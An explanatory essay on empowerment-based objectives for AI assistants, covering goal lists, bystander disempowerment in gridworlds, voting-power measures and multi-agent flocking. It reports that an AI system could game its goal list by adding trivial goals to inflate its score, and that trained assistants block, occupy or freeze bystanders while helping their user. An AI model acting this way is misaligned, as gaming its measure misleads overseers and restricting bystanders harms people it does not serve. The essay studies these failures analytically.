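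The researchers warn that the simulation favours agreement between empowerment and goal revelation. The person might want any of the outcomes, so there are no useless switches. The person also knows exactly what each action does, so nothing corresponds to a swapped machine. Adding either feature can eliminate the agreement. The simulation also has only one step, so useless influence can't build up as it does over 30 moves. As the simulated worlds grew, the correlation between the two measures fell from 0.863 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.700 with twelve actions and eight outcomes. Real environments have far more outcomes, most of which nobody cares about, so the switch board seems closer to everyday life than the random tables do.

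The simulation also shows why goal revelation is a poor target even when nothing has gone wrong. In a third of the states, two goals called for the same action, so an observer could not tell them apart even though the person was acting as well as she could. Someone who turns on a lamp to read looks the same as someone who turns it on to find her keys. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, events can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would have a reason to make people act differently when there was no need.

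### Who decides which outcomes matter

The obvious way to fix the switch board example is to choose a better outcome variable. If the calculation counts only which room the person is in, the working switches score zero and the working doors still score 3.70 bits. This does not help with the drinks machine, where tea and coffee are already the outcomes that matter. Somebody also has to decide which outcomes to leave out. If one of the switches controls her reading lamp, an assistant that counts only rooms has no reason to keep that switch working.

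Individual power also requires this decision, because it needs a list of goals. Suppose a designer who does not want to prejudge anything treats every combination of a location and seven switch positions as a separate goal, which makes 640 goals. With the switches working, the person can reach 64 of them in three moves, so her individual power is 6 bits if there is no deduction for delay. With the doors working, she can reach 5, which gives 2.32 bits. The useless board again scores higher, and both scores are the same as under the 2005 definition of empowerment. In a world without chance, a perfectly rational person's individual power over such a list is the logarithm of the number of states she can reach.

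The advantage of individual power in the switch-board example comes from the four goals that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues specified in advance. They acknowledge that a different list gives different numbers. Heitzig, one of those colleagues, requires in a paper with Potham that every state belong to at least one goal. This does not settle how finely to divide the states, since a single goal could cover all the switch positions or each position could have its own.

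The division matters because the formula counts every goal on the list equally. If a person's list contains twenty flavours of ice cream and one entry for seeing her daughter, she has 4.32 bits of individual power when she can have any flavour but cannot see her daughter, and 0 bits when she can see her daughter but has no ice cream. To avoid this, an assistant would need to weight the goals, and the weights would have to come from somebody's view of what is important in life.

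Giving every goal equal weight also doesn't answer the objection about dead ends. If every cell counts as one goal, a person's individual power falls as she walks into the dead-end corridor to sit at the far end, just as her empowerment does. An assistant that blocked the opening would put three goals out of her reach and leave the rest available. The calculation includes the cell where she wants to sit, but gives it no more weight than any other.

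Heitzig and Potham propose to derive the list from large language models, which have learned from statistical data about what people in general want. This would avoid collecting data about each person, and the list would probably leave out the switch positions. But it would describe common goals better than rare ones, just as the coding assistant's predictions favoured the choices most programmers make. A goal missing from the list has no weight, so an assistant could make it unattainable without lowering its score.

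The AI system could also draw up the list itself, which seems the worst choice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a system that maximises individual power can game the choice of goals. For example, it could add hundreds of trivial goals already within her reach, which would raise her score without changing anything in her life. Heitzig and Potham raise a related worry, that a system's model of the world and its list of goals may contain errors that inflate its own estimate of how well it is doing.

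The person herself could say which goals belong on the list. This is easier than stating what she wants right now, because she only has to name things she might want one day and would hate to lose the chance of. She would still forget some, and she would need to be able to change the list later. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course, in which the system weights each goal by how likely she is to have it and updates the weights as it learns about her. The system becomes an ordinary assistant that infers goals if the updates are fast, but slow updates keep many options open, including some she is unlikely to use.

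## Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can keep one person's options open by closing somebody else's. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the few good meeting rooms in case she needs them, leaving her colleagues with nowhere to meet. The example comes from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, in which Claire Yang and three colleagues at the University of Washington study what happens to a bystander when an assistant increases its user's influence. The assistant can harm the bystander without intending to, or even knowing that the bystander exists. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, an earlier abstract by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, relates the work to caregiving, where the aim may be to increase a person's autonomy in general rather than to help with one task. A care robot that does this for one patient also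 works near other patients, whose options it could reduce.

### Measuring the bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues calculate the bystander's effective empowerment at every step of an episode and add up the results, giving less weight to later steps:

J = Σ γᵗ × (bystander's effective empowerment at step t)

Bystander disempowerment is the difference between two of these totals:

D = J with a reference assistant − J with the trained assistant

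The reference assistant works in the same world, with the same user and bystander, but chooses its actions at random. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. Suppose the bystander has 0.60 bits of influence at each step with the reference assistant and 0.45 bits with the trained one. Over 50 steps with γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are 23.7 and 17.8 bits, so D is 5.9 bits.

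Earlier research on side effects mostly measured which states an agent could still reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an AI agent for the average drop in how easily it can reach each state, compared with a baseline. Yang and colleagues object that a person might still reach every state, but only because others take him there. For example, hospital staff might wheel a patient through every room on their own schedule, without giving him any control over where he goes.

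Their theorem concerns trade-off actions. An action of the assistant is a trade-off action if, compared with what the reference assistant would do in the same position, it raises the user's expected future total by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, where both amounts are above zero. Let η be the number of extra trade-off actions that the trained assistant takes over an episode, with later ones discounted, and let ε be the most that the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does. The theorem states that the assistant disempowers the bystander if

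η × δ_B > ε

For example, if he loses at least 0.4 bits from each of five extra trade-off actions, he loses at least 2 bits in total. If he gains at most 1.5 bits elsewhere, he is worse off. The user's gain is not part of the inequality, but it explains why an assistant trained to help her would choose such actions.

As written, this tally counts some losses more than once. The loss assigned to an action is the whole difference in the bystander's future total, including the effects of what the assistant will do later. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten steps to close a door that is worth 1 bit to him, and at each step the reference assistant would give up half of the time and leave the door open. He then loses at least 0.5 bits at each step, and the trained assistant takes five more steps than the reference would, so the tally is 2.5 bits for a single door. If the assistant had earlier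 done him a favour that left him 1 bit better off over the whole episode, door included, the theorem would still imply that he was worse off.

The fault can be repaired by calculating the loss from each action as though the assistant behaved like the reference afterward. The losses then add up exactly to the total difference, and the inequality holds. The repaired theorem is that a bystander loses overall when his losses outweigh his gains, which is true but does not predict when that will happen.

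### Three figures on a small grid

To find out how often this happens, the researchers built a test suite called Disempower-Grid. Its worlds are 5 by 5 grids containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal cell, earn a point for reaching it and then get a new goal at random. Boxes block them, and only the assistant can move a box. The assistant learns to increase the user's influence through reinforcement learning, without seeing either person's goal.

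People who always take the shortest path hardly vary their actions, so their effective empowerment would be close to zero under the formal definition. The program therefore uses a different measure. It tries each possible first action in turn, lets everyone move at random for the other two steps of a three-step horizon, and estimates how much information the final position gives about the first action. On an endless empty grid with five moves, the result is 0.71 bits, whereas empowerment in the 2005 sense would be log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits.

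This estimate takes little compute, but it assumes the assistant moves at random during those three steps. If a trained assistant reliably stepped in front of the bystander whichever way he turned, the estimate would give him the same influence as if the assistant were moving at random. The estimate depends only on the positions of boxes and bodies at the start of each calculation and on any freeze in force. The measure is therefore less sensitive to the assistant's behaviour than the definition implies, and closer to the reachability measures that Yang and colleagues set out to improve on.

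They generated 400 layouts under four conditions that gave the assistant different powers. An assistant with a body occupies a cell and has to walk up to a box to move it, while one without a body can move any box on the grid. They also compared the empowerment objective with goal inference. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| Assistant's powers | Empowerment | Goal inference |
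|---|---|---|
| Has a body (two conditions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| No body, can move any box | 31% | 58% |
| No body, can move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These rates apply to worlds designed to bring out the problem. The program that generates them places the user in a cell with few open neighbours and puts boxes beside her, so that she needs help. It keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so he starts with a clear route and has little to gain from an assistant. The definition also counts any positive D as disempowerment, whether the bystander loses a tenth of a bit or nearly all his empowerment. The table shows that the problem does not depend on one arrangement of walls, but it does not measure how often the problem would arise in an office or a hospital.

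### Blocked hallways, occupied goals and frozen people

The simplest way for the assistant to take away the bystander's influence is to block them with a box. In one hand-built grid, the assistant pushed a box to the right to make room for the user, which blocked the bystander's way out of a hallway. Stepping aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much, but the assistant's objective gave it no reason to prefer that, or to pull the box back afterwards. When the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much.

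An assistant without a body can block a path from across the grid or leave a box on the bystander's goal. An assistant with a body can end up standing on the goal itself, because it has to stop somewhere when it finishes helping and does not know which cell the bystander wants. The bystander then cannot score until it moves, but his measured influence may barely change. On an open grid, an assistant two cells away reduces the number of cells he can reach in two steps from 13 to 12, which lowers his empowerment from 3.70 to 3.58 bits. The loss is the same whether the cell is his goal or one he would never visit because, as with the board of useless switches, empowerment does not account for which outcomes matter to him.

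Freezing is the most direct method. In the version with this power, the assistant can stop the bystander from moving for four steps. During that time his actions have no effect, so his influence is zero. In a hand-built example, an assistant trained only to increase the user's empowerment froze the bystander more often as training went on.

An assistant can increase the user's empowerment by restricting a bystander, because the bystander's freedom to move adds noise to the channel between her actions and their outcomes. Suppose the user is equally likely to wait or to step into the next cell, and half of the time the bystander gets there first. Her action and her final position then share 0.311 bits of information, the same as for someone who pushes at the stiff-latched door half of the time. If the assistant freezes the bystander somewhere out of her way, she always gets the cell when she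 tries, and her action and final position share 1 bit.

Goal inference nevertheless does much worse when freezing is possible, probably because its objective depends only on the user's route to her goal. A bystander might step into that route, so freezing him anywhere else removes a risk without lowering the assistant's score. The empowerment objective depends on all the cells around the user, so freezing a bystander next to her sometimes lowers the assistant's score because he becomes a fixed obstacle for four steps.

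Outside gridworlds, the closest equivalent to a freeze might be an AI agent locking a shared file to keep a colleague's edits from interfering with its user's. An assistant that knew exactly what its user wanted would have a stronger reason to do this than one that only kept her options open.

The results therefore count against the idea, suggested by the paper's original title, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, that empowerment is at fault. The harm arises because the assistant's objective leaves out the bystander, and switching to goal inference made it worse in all four conditions, though only by five or six points in the two where the assistant has a body. Empowerment worked better as a test than as an objective. A fall in the bystander's influence exposed the freezing assistant in almost every layout, and the researchers did not have to list freezing as a harm in advance. The same test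 works on any assistant, including one that was not trained to increase empowerment.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's influence as well. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 versions of one layout. The walls, boxes and starting positions were the same in every version, but the locations of the goal and of a key that people had to collect first varied. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and stopped the assistant from pushing a box in.

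They then trained an assistant on those 106 layouts to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. The bystander's influence rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, while the user earned significantly less than with an assistant of her own. An appendix to the first version of the paper counts 51 layouts with a gain and 55 without, which would make the share 48%. Where the bystander's influence rose, it was on average only 2.08% higher than with an assistant that acted at random, so this objective mostly prevented harm.

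The researchers credit this remedy to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), but the two objectives differ. The 2020 version is the capacity of a single channel from everyone's combined actions to the next state. With three agents that had to spread out over three landmarks, it cut collisions from 53.3% to 13.3% and raised success from 80.5% to 95.9%. Those agents shared a reward, so it did not matter which of them had the influence. But if one person controls eight independent switches and another controls none, the group has 8 bits, the same as if each controlled four.

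A sum of individual empowerments also can't distinguish an even split from one person having all the influence, because 4 + 4 equals 8 + 0. The sum gives the bystander the same weight as the user. Yang and colleagues don't argue for this weighting, and they leave open whose interests an assistant should serve. Equal weight is hard to justify for a wheelchair, whose user depends on it far more than a passer-by does, but easier to justify for an agent that manages a building's shared rooms.

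Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, suggest several other ways for an AI agent to take others into account, though they work with the rewards that others can expect rather than with empowerment. The agent can multiply each person's reward by an adjustable "caring coefficient", or consider only the person who would be worst off. It can also lose reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, without earning any for leaving them better off. The following invented example applies these rules to influence. Suppose the bystander starts with 1.0 bits and the assistant has three options:

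| Option | User's influence | Bystander's influence | Rule that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the hallway | 2.0 bits | 0.2 bits | User only |
| Step aside | 1.8 bits | 1.0 bits | User, with a penalty for harm to the bystander |
| Clear the hallway for the bystander | 1.4 bits | 1.6 bits | Equal sum, or the worst-off person |

The penalty seems the best fit for a personal assistant. The user gives up 0.2 bits to spare the bystander a loss of 0.8, but not another 0.4 to give him help he never had. With several bystanders, the agent can still harm one of them if its user gains enough to cover the penalty. Setting the coefficient requires judging how much harm to others one person's convenience justifies.

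### Which world to compare with

The definition of bystander disempowerment, like any penalty for harm, needs a baseline. A randomly acting assistant is a strange choice because it also affects the bystander. Suppose the bystander would have 0.70 bits of influence with no assistant, 0.50 with one that pushes boxes at random and 0.55 with the trained one. D is then −0.05 bits per step, so the trained assistant counts as having helped him, although he would have more influence with no assistant.

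This problem may be worst in the freezing condition. If the reference assistant chooses among 14 actions and one of them is a freeze, the bystander will be frozen about a quarter of the time. A trained assistant that froze him slightly less often would then not count as disempowering him. This could partly explain why the empowerment assistant had its lowest rate, 27%, in the condition where it had the most power over him.

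The bystander never agreed to have an assistant nearby, so the natural comparison is a world without one. Research on side effects shows that such baselines have problems. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause, such as a diner eating the sushi on a conveyor belt. An agent that compares the world with one in which it did nothing may undo its own work, for example by rescuing a vase from the belt, collecting its reward and then putting the vase back. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds that doing nothing can be unsafe, such as when the agent is driving a car.

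These objections matter most when the baseline is part of the agent's training objective. An assistant that does nothing would be easy to add as a baseline for evaluating a finished assistant on a 5 by 5 grid. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a similar comparison for a person who takes advice from an AI system. His index of disempowerment is the value the person could have attained with no AI, minus the value of the path they are on. He acknowledges that this baseline stays fixed, although people lose skills they stop using.

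Even with a perfect baseline, it would be unclear what counts as harm. The user starts boxed into a corner, and after the assistant frees her, she moves around a grid of at most 25 cells and gets in the bystander's way. His influence falls because she has gained the freedom he already had. Few people would say that someone who can finally get into a crowded shop harms the other shoppers by taking up space. The measure doesn't distinguish this kind of loss from one caused by a blocked hallway, so a positive D is a reason to look at what happened but doesn't by itself show that the assistant did harm.

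### People who push back and people nobody modelled

The simulated bystanders take the shortest path and never adapt. A real person who found a box in the hallway would ask somebody to move it, complain about the robot or start using another door. These responses could reduce the loss or only hide it, since someone who has stopped using the hallway no longer gets stuck there.

An objective that includes bystanders also needs a model of what each of them can do, which Yang and colleagues call potentially unrealistic when there are many. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of people, so the harder problem is knowing who they are. For example, the coworkers who can't find a meeting room may not have tried to book one yet. In a large group, one person's influence also becomes small whatever the assistant does. A plain sum doesn't measure how evenly influence is spread, so Heitzig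 and Potham use a total for whole populations that takes fairness into account.

Many effects on bystanders are unrelated to where they can walk. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for one user, describes families who share an account, where parents can read their children's conversations and the children lose control over those conversations. It also describes a case where an impersonator got an assistant to broadcast false claims about someone else. Measuring empowerment in such cases would require an outcome variable that covers privacy and reputation, and a model of what the child or the slandered person could have done about either.

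## An electorate and a flock: one person's influence among many

The bystander in the previous section lost influence because an assistant blocked his way or froze him. In a large group, a person can have almost no influence even though nobody has done anything to her. A single vote hardly ever changes the result of a national election, and a bird that turns away from its flock soon realigns with it. How to describe the influence of such individuals depends partly on whether they all affect one shared result or each affects their own future.

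### One result for everybody

In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv model the shared result as the output of a multiple-access channel. In this model, which comes from telephone and radio engineering, several senders transmit to one receiver. A table gives the probability of each outcome for every combination of the senders' actions. The channel's joint capacity is the most information the senders can transmit if they can coordinate their actions freely.

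Suppose 101 people decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and 100 of them vote by tossing a fair coin. The remaining voter changes the result only if the others split 50 to 50, which happens with probability 0.080. Yes therefore wins 54% of the time if she votes yes and 46% if she votes no. The capacity between her vote and the result is about 0.0046 bits. With a million other voters, the chance of a tie falls to 0.0008 and the capacity falls to about 0.00000046 bits.

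When a voter's chance of being decisive is small, the voter's capacity is about 0.72 times the square of that chance. The chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so the capacity is inversely proportional to the number of voters. The capacities of all the voters therefore add up to about 0.46 bits in both electorates. But the voters jointly control 1 bit, because they can produce either result by voting together, so the sum leaves out more than half of their influence.

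If all the voters toss coins and officials read out the 101 ballots one at a time, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the result. The first ballot removes 0.0046 bits on average, because so many others are still to come. The last ballot removes 0.080 bits on average, because it decides the result only if the other 100 have tied. The 101 reductions add up to exactly 1 bit. Multiplying the first ballot's reduction by 101 gives only 0.46 bits, because it treats every ballot as if it were the first.

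Treating every ballot as if it were cast last gives the opposite error. A voter who knows how the other 100 people voted has 1 bit of influence if they are tied and none otherwise, which averages 0.080 bits. The sum is about 8 bits for all 101 voters and about 800 bits for an electorate of a million, although the decision is still a single yes or no.

Diskin and Koppel (2010), in *Voting power*, use the same two ideas to measure the power of voters. A voter's "informativeness" is the average uncertainty about the result that her vote alone removes, and her "control" is the average uncertainty about the result that remains once everyone else has voted. When 101 people vote by coin flip, each voter's informativeness is 0.0046 bits and her control is 0.080 bits. Informativeness comes closer to describing the position of a voter on election day, while control describes that of a senator who votes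 last in a roll call.

### Voters who are not coins

The chance of being decisive is an older idea than either measure. According to Felsenthal and Machover's *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), the British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf, among others, later reinvented it. Penrose also noticed that, if everyone votes by coin flip, a voter's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half her chance of being decisive, which is 54% in the example.

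This link no longer holds when opinion leans one way. Suppose the other 100 voters each vote yes with probability 0.6. The chance that they tie, leaving the remaining voter to decide the outcome, falls from 0.080 to about 0.010, and her capacity falls to about 0.0009 bits. If she votes yes, she is still on the winning side 98% of the time.

Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, point out that margins in large elections are usually much wider than the margins of around a tenth of a percentage point that coin-flip voting among a million people would produce. Of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century, none ended in a tie and about 500 ended within 1,000 votes. If those close results were spread evenly over the possible margins, a single vote would decide such an election about once in 40,000 times.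 With coin-flip voting in a district of 200,000 people, a single vote would be decisive about once in 560 times.

With the more realistic figure, the voters' individual capacities also no longer add up to 0.46 bits. In that district, they add up to about 0.00009 bits if each side is equally likely to win. The chance of being decisive is now inversely proportional to the number of voters instead of its square root, so the sum keeps shrinking as the electorate grows, while the joint capacity is still 1 bit.

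How we model other people's behavior can even change who seems to have the most influence. In US presidential elections, most states give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state. If each vote is modeled as a coin flip, voters in large states have disproportionate power. Gelman and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared when they instead modeled votes using the 2000 results plus random variation at the national, regional, state and local levels.

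Diskin and Koppel designed their measures for cases in which votes depend on each other, but dependence makes the numbers harder to interpret. Suppose two of the 101 voters are a couple who always vote the same way, while the other 99 toss coins. Each partner's informativeness is 0.018 bits, four times what it would be if they voted independently, because each vote also reveals the other. But each has zero control, because the other partner's vote already determines theirs.

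How much each partner can influence depends on why they agree. If the husband copies his wife, she controls two votes and he controls none. If both follow the same newspaper, each controls one vote, and the newspaper controls two. Past votes look the same in either case. Gelman and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining voting power as the effect of changing one vote while every other vote stays the same, not as the information the vote gives about the others. Empowerment is also based on setting an action rather than observing it, although the modeller still has to decide whether the husband's vote would change when his wife's does.

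### Two switches and a committee of two

Many staircases have a lamp with a switch at each end, and the lamp is on whenever the two switches are in different positions. If the person upstairs sets her switch by tossing a coin and the person downstairs doesn't know the result, he has no influence over the lamp, like the lever's owner who does not know that day's wiring. If he also tosses a coin and she doesn't know the result, each has 0 bits of influence, although together they have 1 bit. If each knows the position of the other's switch, each has 1 bit, and their individual influences add up to 2 bits.

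Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv describe such sharing with a capacity region, the set of information rates that the two people can achieve at the same time. On the staircase, the two rates add up to at most 1 bit. If one person leaves her switch alone, the other has full control of the lamp. Taking turns gives each of them half a bit on average, but requires a signal that both can see, such as the day of the week.

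Another example from Capdepuy and colleagues works like a committee of two people who settle ties by tossing a coin. If the members vote independently, the committee transmits at most half a bit per decision, because the coin decides half of the votes. If they always agree, it transmits a full bit. Capdepuy and colleagues also sampled channels with two agents, two actions each and four outcomes, and found that coordination never more than doubled the capacity. They have not proved that this limit holds in general.

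Capdepuy and colleagues prove that a common signal cannot increase the information that agents send by more than the signal itself contains, so the extra half bit has to come from the signal. If both committee members vote as the chair tells them to by text message, the committee has its full bit of control over the decision, but the chair is the one using it. The joint capacity is the same if the members instead talk until they agree. A high joint capacity therefore shows that a group could act as one, but not who would be deciding for it.

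### Losing half of the decisions

Suppose an electorate of 101 people votes on many questions, and an official secretly replaces half the results with coin flips. Even a unanimous electorate then gets its way only 75% of the time. The electorate's joint capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.19 bits. If the official instead replaces half the results with "no", a unanimous "no" always succeeds and a unanimous "yes" succeeds half the time. This is the same channel as the door with the stiff latch, and its capacity is 0.32 bits.

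The electorate loses less in the second case because a "yes" can only come from the voters. It would lose even less if the official announced which results were replaced, because the voters would fully control the other half and have a capacity of 0.5 bits. When the replacements are secret, the electorate cannot tell its own effects from the official's.

Replacing results with a good forecast of what voters want would be harder to notice. If the forecast is nearly always right, hardly anyone has reason to complain, and the loss of influence becomes visible only when voters change their minds. But the forecast for each question doesn't depend on the ballots, so the capacity is again 0.32 bits if the voters know the forecast.

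The table compares these cases with others, again for 101 people. The middle columns show the sum of each person's influence, and the last column shows the influence of everyone treated as one agent. The other voters vote by coin toss in every row except the one where opinion leans to one side.

| Rule for decisions | Sum if others' votes are unknown | Sum if others' votes are known | Joint capacity |
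|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.46 bits | 8.0 bits | 1 bit |
| Majority, and others lean 60 to 40 | 0.09 bits | 1.0 bits | 1 bit |
| Majority, with half of the results replaced by coin flips | 0.12 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Majority, with half of the results replaced by "no" | 0.15 bits | 2.6 bits | 0.32 bits |
| One member decides everything | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

When one member takes over every decision, the sum with unknown votes more than doubles, from 0.46 to 1 bit. An AI system or a government that maximised this sum would therefore prefer a dictator to a majority vote. Capacity grows roughly with the square of a person's chance of being decisive, so the sum favours unequal influence. The sum with known votes falls from 8 bits to 1, which is more sensible, but its size depends on how close the vote is. The joint capacity stays the same because the group includes the dictator.

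An average has the same faults as the sum, and it also shrinks as the group grows. When the electorate grows from 101 to a million, the average with unknown votes falls from 0.0046 to 0.00000046 bits. By adding new citizens on this scale, a country would seem to disempower its existing ones by a factor of thousands, although the rules and the joint capacity stay the same.

Smaller concentrations of influence also raise the sum of capacities. Among nine people who vote by coin flip, each is decisive 27% of the time. If five of them agree to vote as a bloc, following the majority within the bloc, each of the five is decisive 37.5% of the time and the other four never are. The sum of the nine capacities rises from 0.49 to 0.52 bits. The average chance of being decisive falls from 27% to 21%, which fits a theorem sketched by Gelman and colleagues that no rule has a higher average than simple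 majority when votes are coin flips. Averaging the chance of being decisive is therefore better than averaging capacities, but the average still doesn't show that four people have no influence.

Felsenthal and Machover argue that a change of rules can give every voter more influence over a public decision, so it would be a mistake to fix the totals by dividing the 1 bit of joint capacity among the voters. They say game theorists have long made this mistake by treating influence as a prize of fixed size and measuring each voter's share of it. For example, suppose three people can act only if all of them agree. Each is decisive 25% of the time if the others decide by coin toss. If a fourth person joins and any three of the four can act, each is decisive 37.5% of the time. The original three all have more influence, but each one's share of the total has fallen from a third to a quarter.

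The two committees also have the same joint capacity of 1 bit, since each can act or not act if all its members cooperate. The sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure in 1971 that distinguishes them. Felsenthal and Machover describe it as the probability that a proposal passes when everyone votes by coin toss. It is 1/8 for the committee of three and 5/16 for the committee of four. For a body of 101 members that requires unanimity, it is about 4 in 10³¹, while the joint capacity is still 1 bit. Joint capacity assumes that members can agree without effort, but in a sizeable group, reaching agreement usually takes most of the effort.

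### Other people as noise

Drivers on a road mostly care about where their own car goes, but they get in each other's way. The interference channel models this kind of situation, as when several pairs of people hold separate conversations within earshot of each other. Each agent sends information to its own future through its actions, and the other agents' actions add noise.

The presence of others can sometimes increase an agent's empowerment. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv put two agents on an 8 by 8 grid whose opposite edges join. The agents could block each other's moves, and each could sense its own position and between 0 and 6 bits of information about the other's. When the agents could collide, empowerment rose with the amount of information each had about the other's position. Neither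 collisions nor this information raised empowerment alone.

The baseline in this experiment is low, though, because the calculation assumed that an agent uses the same mixture of moves wherever it is. An agent that starts at a random cell and moves one step is then equally likely to end up anywhere, whatever its move, so on its own it has no measured influence. When the other agent is in the way, the two agents' positions carry some information about the move, and this accounts for most of the influence measured. All the values in the experiment were below 0.02 bits.

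In a second experiment, many agents moved at random on a larger grid, and each could sense only how crowded its surroundings were. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate number of agents with all three sensors the researchers tried. This is also partly because of what the sensors detect. A lone agent has no neighbours to detect, however freely it moves, and an agent in a dense crowd cannot move.

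The researchers then let 1,000 agents on a 100 by 100 grid move towards whichever surroundings had given the highest empowerment so far, and updated the empowerment estimates after every million moves. The agents formed dense clusters without being programmed to, and some clusters were surrounded by a ring of other agents, like a membrane. These structures sometimes raised empowerment and so reinforced the behaviour that produced them, but none lasted.

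### How to calculate influence among many agents

These experiments counted outcomes in small worlds. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, by Shah, Polani and two colleagues, handles agents that move continuously, whose outcomes cannot be counted. The method starts from the path that everything would follow if no agent acted. It treats each action as a push away from this path and calculates how far the push would shift each agent's state by the end of the horizon. It assumes that doubling a push doubles its effect, which is accurate only for small pushes.

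The calculation also assumes that the pushes and the sensor noise are Gaussian, and that each agent has a limited budget for its pushes. If an agent can affect only one quantity, such as its heading, its empowerment is

E = ½ log₂ (1 + g² P / N)

Here g is the effect of a push by the end of the horizon, P is the budget, and N is the sensor noise plus the variation that other agents' pushes cause in this agent's state. With g = 1, P = 15 and N = 1, empowerment is ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits. If the other agents' pushes add 4 units of noise, N rises to 5 and empowerment falls to 1 bit.

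An agent that can push in several directions has to divide its budget among them, and the best division follows a rule called water-filling. Suppose the noise is 1 unit in one direction and 3 units in another, both with g = 1, and the budget is 4 units. The agent puts 3 units into the quieter direction and 1 into the noisier one, so that noise plus budget adds up to 4 in both, like water settling level over an uneven floor. Its empowerment is ½ log₂ 4 + ½ log₂ (4/3), or about 1.21 bits. With a budget of only 1 unit, it would put everything into the quieter direction.

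Each agent's best division depends on what the others do, so the program uses iterative water-filling. It finds each agent's best division in turn, holding the others fixed, and repeats the cycle until no division changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing only its own division.

For example, suppose two agents each have a budget of 2 to split between two directions, each direction has 1 unit of noise, and each agent's pushes reach the other at full strength. If both start by spending everything on the same direction, each has 0.37 bits. The first agent then faces 3 units of noise in that direction and only 1 in the other, so it switches. The second has no reason to move, and each ends up with 0.79 bits. But if both start with an even split, each faces 2 units of noise in either direction, neither changes, and each has 0.58 bits.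 The influence the program reports therefore depends on its starting guess. Shah and colleagues cite conditions under which only one equilibrium exists, but these two agents are too strongly coupled to meet them.

The equilibrium also does not describe what the agents actually do. Each agent's influence is calculated as if the others were pushing at random with their whole budgets. Each agent then chooses the action that most raises empowerment at the next step, assuming that the others do nothing at that moment. But in the simulation the others steer deliberately, much as real voters choose deliberately.

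### Two pendulums and a flock

The smallest test in Shah and colleagues' paper has two pendulums side by side. Each agent can turn only its own pendulum at the hinge, but an elastic cord connects the tips. Each agent's outcome variable is its own angle, and the horizon is 1.3 seconds. A pendulum counts as "up" if it is within about 57 degrees of vertical.

When both agents sought their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the strong one tended to swing upright and stay there, while the cord kept the weak one from doing the same. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright at once, though each generally had less empowerment than a strong agent that dominated its partner. The researchers call this regime cooperative, but neither agent was trying to help the other, and the cooperation would presumably end if one grew stronger.

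They then made the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand pendulum could then reach the top with much less strength than before, and a stronger helper widened the range of strengths at which it succeeded. As with assistants serving one user in a shared grid, the result depended mainly on whose influence the stronger party tried to increase.

The larger test uses a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed over a flat area whose opposite edges join. The flock follows a 1995 model by the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues, in which each agent turns towards the average direction of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues added a control that lets each agent also turn itself, and the outcome variable is the agent's heading.

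Under the Vicsek rule, the flock soon moved in one direction. The order parameter, which is 1 when all the headings agree and close to 0 when they cancel out, rose towards 1, and average empowerment fell steadily as it did so. When the agents instead sought empowerment, the order parameter stayed near 0 and empowerment stayed much higher. The flock was still organised, gathering into a band with two streams moving in opposite directions.

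A likely reason is that a neighbour's pull corrects small deviations in an aligned flock. If an agent turns slightly away, the others turn it back, and little of its push is left at the end of the horizon. In the formula above, an agent with g = 1 has 2 bits, and one whose neighbours undo half of each push has g = 0.5 and 1.12 bits. In many versions of the model, a neighbour heading the opposite way amplifies small deviations instead, because its pull is proportional to the sine of the angle between the two headings. The pull is zero when the headings are exactly opposed and grows when the agent turns a little to either side, which carries the agent further in the direction it chose. With neighbours of both kinds, the two effects tend to cancel. The agents can end up in two streams without knowing any of this, because each moves towards places where its turns have more effect.

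An agent in this world influences almost only its near neighbors. Shah and colleagues found that the effect of one agent's pushes on another's state was about 700 times weaker at distances between 1.8 and 3.5 units than at distances below 1.8. The program could therefore ignore most pairs, which makes the calculation manageable for large groups. It also means the streams arose among agents that mostly had no effect on each other.

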